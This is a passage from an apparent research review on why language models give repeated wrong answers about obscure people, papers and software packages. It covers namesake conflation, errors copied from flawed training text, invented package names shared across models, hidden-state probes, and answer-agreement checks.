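The two overshadowing papers don't include that experiment. In a sample from the 2025 paper's location task, five training examples pair different events with "Dubai" and one pairs another event with "Istanbul". None of these events has a famous namesake. All six examples begin with the same question about where the event happened, so the shared part is the question's wording and the rare part is the whole description of the event. A model that answers "Dubai" to everything has learned a default answer, much like the blind guesses in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

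The closest case in either paper is a single question asking DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. The answer included Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. This conflation of two works with similar titles fits the view well, but one example can't show how often this happens.

Other work tests shared names more directly. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021) evaluated systems that match a name in a text to the right entry in a database. All of them did much worse on an entity when a more common one had a similar name. The paper attributes this to the systems' reliance on prior popularity. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) found a bias towards popular entities in systems that retrieve documents. Neither paper tests a model answering from memory.

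*To Know or Not To Know* (2024) tests language models on names with more than one reading. For example, one prompt asks for the founding year of the company Jaguar. The researchers compared how often models chose each reading with the number of Wikipedia page views for that reading. Where several companies or people shared a name, they kept only the most popular one, so the study leaves out the obscure namesakes that matter most here.

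### People without a famous rival

Overshadowing by a namesake is a plausible explanation for a stable conflation when one bearer of the name is far better known than the other. One can test this by comparing the model's answers with and without "the botanist" in the question. If the distribution of answers is the same, the model is ignoring the detail, as the 2024 definition requires. If adding the words makes the model answer "Ghent" in some samples, the botanist's own birthplace has some influence on the answer.

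Most obscure people have no famous namesake, so the view can explain errors about them only if something else in the question is shared with a better-known entity. This may explain errors like the one about Brian Hood, if reports of the charges and convictions in the banknote affair were more prominent than reports of his role in exposing it.

If a particular botanist never appears in the training text, the model has no rare fact about them to overshadow. A model that still gives the cyclist's birthplace has mistaken one person for the other, and no change to decoding can recover the right town. The low rank of correct answers on PopQA, described earlier, suggests that this is common, because a known fact that was narrowly outranked would still be near the top.

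## The view that the error comes from the training text

Guessing, surname clues and overshadowing can all produce errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. A fourth explanation is that the text itself is wrong, and the model accurately recalls a false statement about an obscure thing. Suppose the forgotten botanist from Ghent appears in a single online catalogue, which mistakenly gives the birthplace as Bruges. A model that has memorised the entry will answer "Bruges" every time, just as it would repeat a correct birthplace.

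The writer of the training text may not have made a mistake. For example, a programmer may refer to a package by a nickname or write code that loads a file found only in one project. A model may wrongly treat the nickname or file name as the name of a public package, which a reader of the original text would not do.

### A phrase from a bad scan

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an unusually clear example. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed it in 22 papers.

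Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which come from different companies, still make the error. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely entered it through Common Crawl, a vast collection of scraped web pages.

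Models are unlikely to invent this phrase independently, so a common source in the training text is a very plausible explanation. However, the prompts came from documents that contain the error, so the test doesn't show how often a model would use the phrase in answer to an ordinary question. A model that has learned a falsehood also won't necessarily repeat it every time. In the GPT-3.5 example, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely prediction. If that were the only alternative, the phrase would have a probability of 0.69, and ten samples at temperature 1 would all contain it only about 2% of the time.

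### What the view predicts

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of public text, so if an error comes from that text, other models should often make it too. If it comes from something peculiar to one model, such as its fine-tuning examples, other models should usually give a different answer.

Models can share an error without having read a false statement. Models that have learned where people called Petkov usually come from may all misplace the Petkov from Toronto, and models that have read far more about the cyclist than about the botanist may all confuse the two in the same direction. A shared error therefore shows only that the models' errors have a common cause, which may be accurate text from which they drew the same wrong conclusion.

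A lack of overlap between models' errors is also weak evidence against the view. One model may have memorised a rare false statement that a smaller model was trained on but did not retain, or that another developer filtered out. Finding the source requires searching the training text.

### Five models and the same invented names

The most recent large measurement of shared errors concerns software packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment of Spracklen and colleagues with five newer models from four companies. In April 2026 he asked each model the same 39,969 programming questions, once each. About half came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. Five answers are missing, which leaves 199,840.

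In the fourth version of his paper, from November 2026, Churilov checks the names against the live Python and JavaScript registries. He counts a name as absent only if two separate lookups fail to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compares the date of each existing package with the date of the model's answer, so a name registered afterwards still counts as invented.

| Model | Invented names as a share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name | Refusals |
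|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

The shares of mentions are close to those of commercial models in 2024, which averaged 5.2%. Models with public parameters averaged 21.7% that year, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only such model in this group, no longer stands out. GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by mentions and best by answers because it refused nearly a third of the questions. Every model produced more invented names for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier finding.

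To compare two models, Churilov divides the number of invented names they share by the number that either of them produced. This overlap averaged 0.219 over the ten pairs and ranged from 0.173 to 0.342. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, sharing 344 of 1,005 names. Churilov says he can't tell whether the cause is shared training data or similar naming habits. The two Claude models had an overlap of only 0.176, so having the same developer did not make their errors more alike.

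All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Of the 104, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, meaning that adding, deleting or changing a single character gives a real name. This looks like imperfect recall of real packages, but there is no control for chance. The registries hold about five million names, so a short invented name may well be one edit away from a real one by accident. Churilov therefore stopped counting names two edits away, a looser criterion that 81 of the 104 would meet.

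He suggests two mechanisms for the shared names:

- Tutorials, posts and documentation may refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its modules. Models from different companies read the same pages and learn the same wrong name.
- Models may extend a naming convention too far. Four of the JavaScript names follow a pattern that the Ember project uses for parts of its main package, which nobody can install separately.

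In the first mechanism, the error comes from the training text. The second resembles the surname effect, since the training text is accurate but the models generalize wrongly from it. Churilov did not search any training text, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 104 names come from each mechanism. The wording of the questions may also have influenced the names. For example, if a user asks how to convert one file format into another, several models could build the same package name from the names of the two formats.

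The corrections to earlier versions removed some of the apparent evidence for shared errors. Those versions reported 127 shared names. The stored data gave 139, but 26 of these came only from correct import statements. In Python, the name that a program imports can differ from the name of the package to install, so the checking method had marked working code as wrong. Other names belonged to packages that already existed. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, from a reported range of 4.62–6.10%. Some misjudged names probably remain, because the list that Churilov used to match modules to packages covers only about 1,157 common names. He expects that most of these are names few models produce.

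Churilov also withdrew his explanation for why the smaller Claude model invented fewer names than the larger one. He had attributed the difference partly to an extended reasoning setting, but his code had never switched that setting on.

Somebody could also make an invented name real by registering a package under it. Churilov accidentally published his list of shared names, which stayed public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. In about six months, people registered 1 of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each case. The main comparison was too small to detect a rise unless the rate reached about 10%. At least one of the registered packages contained malware.

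The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The models may have learned these names from text written about the packages while they existed, or attackers may have chosen the names because people were already using them by mistake.

Churilov collected one answer per question, so his data don't show whether a model would repeat a name if asked again. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training.

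### Why the overlap figures differ

These results count something different from earlier work that found low overlap between models, though the two seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that a second model shared only 9.6% of the first model's stable errors. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the distinct names each came from only one model.

| Result | What is counted | When an error counts as shared |
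|---|---|---|
| 9.6% shared (Tan and colleagues) | Questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error | Llama-3.1-70B consistently gives the same wrong answer to the same question |
| 81% not shared (Spracklen and colleagues) | Distinct invented names from 16 models | Any other model produced the name at least once |
| 0.219 average overlap (Churilov) | Distinct invented names from two models | Both produced the name at least once, for any question |
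| 42% shared by all five (from Churilov's counts) | Every mention of an invented name | All five models produced the name at least once |

The 9.6% figure comes from the strictest test, which requires the second model to consistently give the same wrong answer to the same question.

Churilov's overlap is more generous and needs converting before anyone compares it with a percentage. If two models invent equally many names and their overlap is $J$, the share of one model's names that the other also invents is

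$$\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

This gives about 36% for $J = 0.219$ and about 51% for $J = 0.342$. The figure is also higher because shared names can come from different questions.

A count of distinct names can be misleading because it gives one-off names the same weight as common ones. Only 5% of the distinct names in Churilov's data appeared in the output of every one of the five models, but those names made up 42% of all mentions. A user who encounters an invented name therefore has a good chance of encountering a common one, even if most invented names are peculiar to a few models.

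None of the four figures concerns facts about obscure people. A model can construct a package name from the task, so agreement by inference should be more common for package names than for birthdays or thesis titles.

### Searching the training text

Researchers who have a model's training text can search it for the source of an error. In *HALoGEN* (2025), Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues did this for false statements by older models. They distinguished cases where the text contained the correct fact, cases where it contained the false statement or a true one that loses its meaning out of context, and cases where it contained neither.

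Ravichander and colleagues often found matches for the Python package names that models invented. OLMo invented 73 distinct names, and 28 of them (38%) appeared in its training data, which its developers publish. The developers of the other seven models do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched public collections of web text that might resemble it. They found 43% to 72% of the names invented by each of five Llama models, 42% of GPT-3.5's and 52% of GPT-4's. The percentages for these seven models are based on only 25 to 61 names each.

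They then read some of the matching documents for five names per model. Some names referred to files inside one project, and others to a class or function within a larger package. Some packages were deprecated or had a different name in the registry, and some names came from programs in other languages. Nearly all of the statements using these names were true, but a model could misread them. The names from other languages also fit the finding by Spracklen and colleagues that 8.7% of invented Python names were real JavaScript packages.

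A match doesn't prove that the model learned the name there. Some of the names are generic placeholders, which would appear in any large collection of code. To measure how often names match by chance, researchers would need to search for plausible names that no model had invented.

For claims about people, the search more often suggested that false text was not the source of the error. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 cases in which models had given United States senators the wrong college. For the Llama models, the correct college commonly appeared in the text they searched. They also examined 100 meetings that each of three models had invented between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The search for false statements about senators covered a sample of ten documents per case, so it could have missed a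 rare source. Senators are also well documented, and a false statement about an obscure person would compete with fewer true ones.

A common check for invented packages assumes that their names don't appear in the training text. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, define an invented package as one that the model could not have seen in training, and test for this by checking whether the registry lists it. The HALoGEN results show that a name can be missing from the registry and still appear in the training text.

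*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that makes such searches much easier. It compares an answer from an OLMo model with all of the model's training data, which runs to trillions of tokens, and shows exact matches in real time. Researchers could ask OLMo about several hundred obscure people, collect the wrong answers that it repeats, and look for the same claims in the data. A search for exact matches would find sentences that the model copied, but finding a claim in different words would need a broader search.

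This view can't explain the error about Brian Hood if, as he said, no website contained the accusations. Outsiders can't check whether ChatGPT's training text contained them, because OpenAI does not publish it.

### References to papers that do not exist

False text can also reach a model through scholarly references, which authors copy from one another. The education researcher Ben Williamson found a manuscript that cited a paper he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he describes searching for the title and finding it with a different set of authors and another journal. This version named him and Nelli Piattoeva, a real co-author of his, but they had not published that paper anywhere.

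In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) reports that Google Scholar had recorded 43 citations of this phantom paper, some from articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay, a librarian, thinks people may have created the reference by mistyping, misremembering or merging two similar papers, although he warns that the dates come from poor sources and may be wrong. Williamson and Piattoeva published on related subjects in 2019 and 2020, so a person or a model could have conflated their real works.

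Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this case, which concluded that models build such references in predictable ways from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If so, each model could produce the same false reference without having read it, and the repeated error would come from accurate text.

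Tay doubts that false references in the training text have much influence, because they make up a tiny fraction of it, and he knows of no experiment on the question. Published counts support his claim that the fraction is tiny. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of about 125.6 million references, or about one in 31,000. The share of papers containing fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that future models trained on such papers may reproduce the false references, but this prediction is untested.

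The fraction of the whole training text is probably the wrong measure for an obscure entity, however. A paper that doesn't exist has no correct record to compete with the false ones, so even a few dozen copies make up nearly all the text about it that a model is trained on. It is unclear whether a few dozen are enough for a model to memorise it. The scanning error suggests that a model can learn a rare phrase, though nobody has counted how many copies GPT-3 was trained on. Tay proposes a suitable test, which is to check whether known phantom references that predate chatbots appear in models' answers more often than expected.

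Some false references are harmless in their original context. A Canadian education report cited films and articles that do not exist, and according to DigiconAsia, some of them came from style guides that describe their examples as fictitious. Educators suspect that someone used a language model to prepare the report. If so, the model may have reproduced the examples accurately but without the warning.

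### What agreement between models shows

References also provide the best case for trusting agreement between models. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Repetition within one model was almost as informative, since 88.9% of references that appeared in at least two of three runs were real, against 28.6% of those that appeared once.

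Naser concludes that invented references vary at random, while real ones recur because they appear in the training data. However, about one in eight titles that two models shared could not be matched to a real reference. This figure overstates the number of shared inventions, since a separate check of 75 unmatched references found that 8 were real and many others were slightly garbled versions of real titles.

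The result also depends on how famous the references are. The real papers that the models named had median citation counts of about 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in those fields generally. Agreement between models therefore mostly confirmed well-known papers. A second model would often fail to name an obscure paper even if the first was right.

The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the chance that the first model is right, $a$ the chance that a second model gives the same answer when the first is right, and $b$ the chance that it does so when the first is wrong. If the two agree, the chance that they are right is

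$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

| Invented example | $p$ | $a$ | $b$ | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous entity | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Obscure entity, errors often shared | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Obscure entity, errors rarely shared | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% |

Tan and colleagues measured an overlap of roughly 0.1, the value in the first two rows, but only for stable errors on trivia or science questions. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for obscure people, and the last two rows show that the conclusion depends on it.

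How easily a model could guess the answer should affect $b$ most. Two models that both call a botanist with a Flemish surname Belgian may be guessing from the surname, so their agreement adds little. If both give the same birthday for the botanist, they probably learned it from the same text or copies of it, because guessed dates rarely match. Their agreement is then good evidence that the date is written down somewhere, but a single mistaken catalogue entry would produce the same agreement as a correct one.

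Models from one family give less independent evidence than models from different companies. In Naser's study, the titles given by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, both real and invented, had an overlap of 0.54, while most pairs of models had an overlap between 0.15 and 0.25. Web search can also make unrelated models depend on the same source. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about Williamson's phantom paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page that cited it. Any other model that found that page could make the same mistake, whatever its training text contained.

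## Whether internal signals separate wrong associations from knowledge

When every sample repeats a mistake and a second model may have learned it too, the remaining option is to examine the hidden states of the model that gave the answer. If these states differ between wrong associations and facts, a probe could flag a wrong association from a single answer. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Some argue that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is true. Others argue that hidden states mostly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and that a model recalls a false attribute in much the same way as a true one.

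### How a model recalls a fact

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mostly reflect recall. They describe recall in three steps, following work by Mor Geva and colleagues from 2023. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the hidden state at every token. Take the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of":

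1. Early layers enrich the hidden state at the name with attributes that the model has learned about that person.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information from the name to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. Upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, in this case "Honolulu".

The same steps can produce a wrong answer. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text, so the model may extract "Chicago" as his birthplace. If the prompt instead names Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned little, the first step adds almost nothing, and the model might answer "Portland" because it is a plausible city. A probe should easily distinguish the Portland answer from a recalled fact, but whether it can also distinguish the Chicago answer is disputed.

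### Probes that predict errors

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed the hidden states at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Most earlier probes used the last token of the question or the answer. They tested the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten sets of tasks, including trivia, mathematics and film roles. On trivia, the change raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for the chat version of Mistral, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama's. The best scores from token probabilities were 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

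These probes did not detect a general signal of truth. A probe trained on one set of tasks rarely beat token probabilities on another unless both sets needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

Orgad and colleagues also sorted the trivia errors by how often they repeated. They drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and called a question "consistently incorrect" if the same wrong answer made up at least half. They then tested whether a probe could distinguish each type of question from all the others, using only the hidden state from the greedy answer. It identified questions with more than ten different answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but scored only 0.59 to 0.67 on consistently incorrect ones. Hidden states therefore predicted varied answers much better than stable errors, consistent with the lower probe scores Tan and colleagues found on stable errors. The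 scores don't show which other questions the probe confused with the consistently incorrect ones. If it confused them with consistently correct ones, that would be good evidence that it detects only recall.

The best evidence that internal signals separate wrong associations from knowledge comes from Orgad and colleagues, who used the probe to choose one of the 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. The gains were large on questions where the model mostly gave one wrong answer but produced the right one at least once. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still usually give a wrong one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which models can't produce some answers that they recognise in multiple-choice questions.

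This use of the probe works only if the right answer appears among the samples. If all 30 samples give Bruges as the forgotten botanist's birthplace, the probe cannot choose the right answer, Ghent. Someone would have to add Ghent to the candidates, and if the model never learned the birthplace, its hidden states would give the probe no basis for favouring Ghent.

### Higher scores since 2024

Later probes work on longer answers and larger models. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or unsupported. They trained probes to flag the unsupported ones as the model wrote them. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. A probe trained together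 with small adjustments to the model reached 0.90.

The labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and the labelling system missed about a fifth of the errors researchers planted in a separate test. The prompts covered famous people and landmark court cases, so the result gives little evidence about obscure people. The probes may have caught some stable errors that sampling missed, but semantic entropy may also work badly on long text, and the experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

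Some of the highest scores come from a task much easier than detecting stable errors. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on a set of simple facts, half of which had the right answer replaced with a wrong one, such as Berlin as the capital of France. If a model has learned the capital of France well, its hidden states can reflect the mismatch between "Berlin" and the answer it would have predicted. In a stable error, the wrong answer is the model's own prediction, so there is no such mismatch to detect. The set's 400 items were also built from only 78 facts, so the same fact may have appeared in both training and testing. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task it was trained on without revealing what the hidden states encode.

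### Signals that a name is familiar

Instead of predicting errors, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that the model recognises the name in the question. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

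$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most directions, and $b$ is a constant. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a mood.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. Across all four types, some directions were active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The name "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity direction, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity one.

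Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs, tests whether these directions affect behaviour. With the unknown-entity direction added, the smaller Gemma chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. With the known-entity direction added, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. Adding the unknown-entity direction also reduced attention to the name, which interferes with the second step of recall. These results are good evidence that the signals help cause refusals, although the added vectors were about twice the usual size of the hidden state and the effects were weaker in the larger models.

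A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. It could get two attributes of a player right and still give a false birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues separately tested questions that a small Gemma chat model didn't refuse, and found a direction that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This direction is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

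In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how internal features, similar to Ferrando and colleagues' directions, influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known entities suppress them. The model therefore answered a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declined the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. They also found a case where a familiar name led to a false answer.

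They then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model probably recognized the name, which turned off the refusal, but could not recall one of his papers and instead chose one that fitted his field.

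This single example doesn't show whether the model would name the same paper every time. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their interventions also had to be strong to have an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

The mechanism could explain why ChatGPT answered questions about Brian Hood instead of declining. A known-name signal would probably have been active for him regardless of what the model had learned about his part in the bribery case.

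The problem should be worse if the forgotten botanist has the same name as a famous cyclist, because the name alone would activate the known-entity signal. The wording of the question may matter, because a language model's hidden state at a given token depends only on that token and those before it. In "Where was the botanist Jan Peeters born?", the word "botanist" can influence how the model processes the name. In "Where was Jan Peeters, the botanist, born?", it can influence only the processing that comes after the name. Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues tested namesakes.

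### Errors that depend on the name and errors that do not

Cheang and colleagues tested the recall view on a larger scale. They used Wikidata, a public database, to build 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out facts that a model could often guess from a name, such as citizenship. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed every prompt with greedy decoding, and Llama got 3,506 right (28.5%).

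They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name and calculated how far the probabilities for the next word moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\ln\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

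where $P$ gives the probability of each word $w$ when the model can attend to the name and $Q$ when it can't. The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose that only two cities are possible. If blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name lowers "Portland" from 0.30 to 0.25, it is only 0.002.

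Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded a threshold, the average divergence for all the right answers, and an unassociated one if it didn't. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated, compared with 14% for Mistral. Because the threshold is an average, some right answers must fall below it, and an error can depend somewhat on the name and still count as unassociated.

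The model's hidden states for associated errors closely resembled those for right answers. In Llama's middle layers, the hidden states at the name were about the same size for associated errors as for right answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. In a later layer, the hidden states at the last token overlapped for associated errors and right answers, while unassociated errors formed a distinct cluster.

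The table gives the AUROC of six detectors on Llama's answers. Each had to separate right answers from one type of error.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
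| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples at temperature 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Apart from the sampling test, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. Mistral's results were similar.

Part of this gap follows from how Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors. They chose errors that depend on the name as much as an average right answer does, so any detector that measures this dependence will struggle to tell the two apart. They acknowledge this problem for attention. They also altered the hidden states at the name and the last token, which affected right answers and associated errors alike. Their strongest evidence is that a probe trained specifically to separate the two reached only 0.69.

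That score is above chance, so the hidden states may carry some information about truth. The probe seems to have used the token just before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in the answer itself, so a probe placed there might do better.

Page views, which come from outside the model, separated unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes did. The probes may therefore have scored high on these errors largely by detecting that a person is obscure. If so, they would also flag many correct answers about obscure people.

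Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline to answer. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, along with 1,000 correct answers it was meant to keep giving, Llama declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated type. It declined questions that had led to associated errors about as often as questions it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. As in the surname experiments of Wang and colleagues, the model had little basis for deciding when to refuse.

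### Obscure and popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues sorted the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows Llama's results for the least-viewed and most-viewed groups, plus two rows calculated from those results.

| | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | about 1% | 29% |
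| Associated errors as a share of right answers and associated errors together | about 17% | 21% |

If associated errors are the stable ones, that counts against the claim that a model is more likely to make stable errors about a person the less it has read about them. To link someone to a false attribute, a model must have learned something about the name. The errors about Hood and Karpathy fit this, because the models had learned a good deal about both.

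The last row suggests that popularity mainly affects how often the model recalls anything. Among answers that depended strongly on the name or were right, about a fifth were wrong in both groups. The figure for the least-viewed people could be anywhere from 8% to 25%, because it is calculated from small, rounded percentages.

However, the experiment can't rule out that models often make stable errors about obscure people. It left out nationality and similar facts, where a surname would most often lead a model to the same wrong answer each time. Most of the right answers were also about well-known people, whose names probably affect the answer strongly, and this raised the threshold that an error about an obscure person had to pass.

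Llama probably rarely conflated people with famous namesakes in its answers about parents, spouses and birthdays. Such an error should depend strongly on the name, so it would usually be classed as associated, and only 1% of answers about the least-viewed people were. Conflation could still be common among obscure people who have a famous namesake, because most people don't have one.

A later study, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that probes use different evidence for obscure subjects. The researchers trained probes on 12 models and then blocked attention to the key words of each question. This reversed the probe's prediction for some answers but made almost no difference for others, even when the researchers removed the question entirely. The predictions that did not depend on the question tended to involve less popular entities and less accurate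 answers.

If a probe can classify "Bruges" as right or wrong without the question, it can't be testing whether the botanist was born there. It may have learned which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. That would help it detect guesses in general, but it would give a true and a false birthplace similar scores if they looked alike.

### Dependence on the name is not repetition

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by whether they depended on the name, not by whether the model repeated them, so their two types are not the same as stable and scattered errors. A model's errors about the botanist could be of either type, and either stable or scattered.

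| | Nearly every sample agrees | Samples differ |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the name changes the answer a lot | "Bruges", because a famous cyclist has the same name | Several Flemish towns, because the surname is Flemish |
| Blocking the name changes little | "Bruges", because the model gives that town for every little-known botanist | A random town each time |

The sampling test only partly links the two classifications. Agreement among five samples separated associated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.62, so the associated errors were somewhat less consistent than the right answers, and some of them probably varied from sample to sample. The test doesn't show how many repeated in every sample, and five samples at temperature 0.7 would make some weak preferences look stable.

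One experiment could measure both how often an answer recurs and how much it depends on the name in the question. Researchers could take prompts like those of Cheang and colleagues, add questions about birthplace and nationality, and include obscure people with and without a famous namesake. For each question, they would draw 30 samples at temperature 1 and measure how much the answer changes when they block the name. They would then train a probe to separate right from wrong answers that depend on the name and recur equally often. A score well above 0.5 on new people would indicate that hidden states carry information about truth, beyond whether the model is recalling something. A score near 0.5 would support the view that they show only recall, at least for that probe.

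The same experiment could also show whether probes catch stable errors that sampling misses. For example, a model might give a default answer such as "Bruges" for every little-known botanist. Inside the model, this should look like an unassociated error, which probes detect well.

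## What agreement between answers can still show

Few chatbot users can train a probe on the model's hidden states, but anyone can ask a question again and compare the answers. If the answers disagree, the user has good reason to doubt them. The dispute is about how far to trust answers that agree.

### Early results on biographies

The two best-known tests of the method on biographies used GPT-3 and an early version of GPT-4. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

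Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, most of them about individuals. Annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong. The table shows how well several detectors picked out each kind of sentence, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. The score is higher when a detector ranks the target sentences above the rest. A random detector's score equals the percentage of sentences in the target group.

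| Detector | Wrong sentences | Entirely wrong sentences, leaving out wholly invented passages | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Same method, with a Wikipedia paragraph in place of the samples | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

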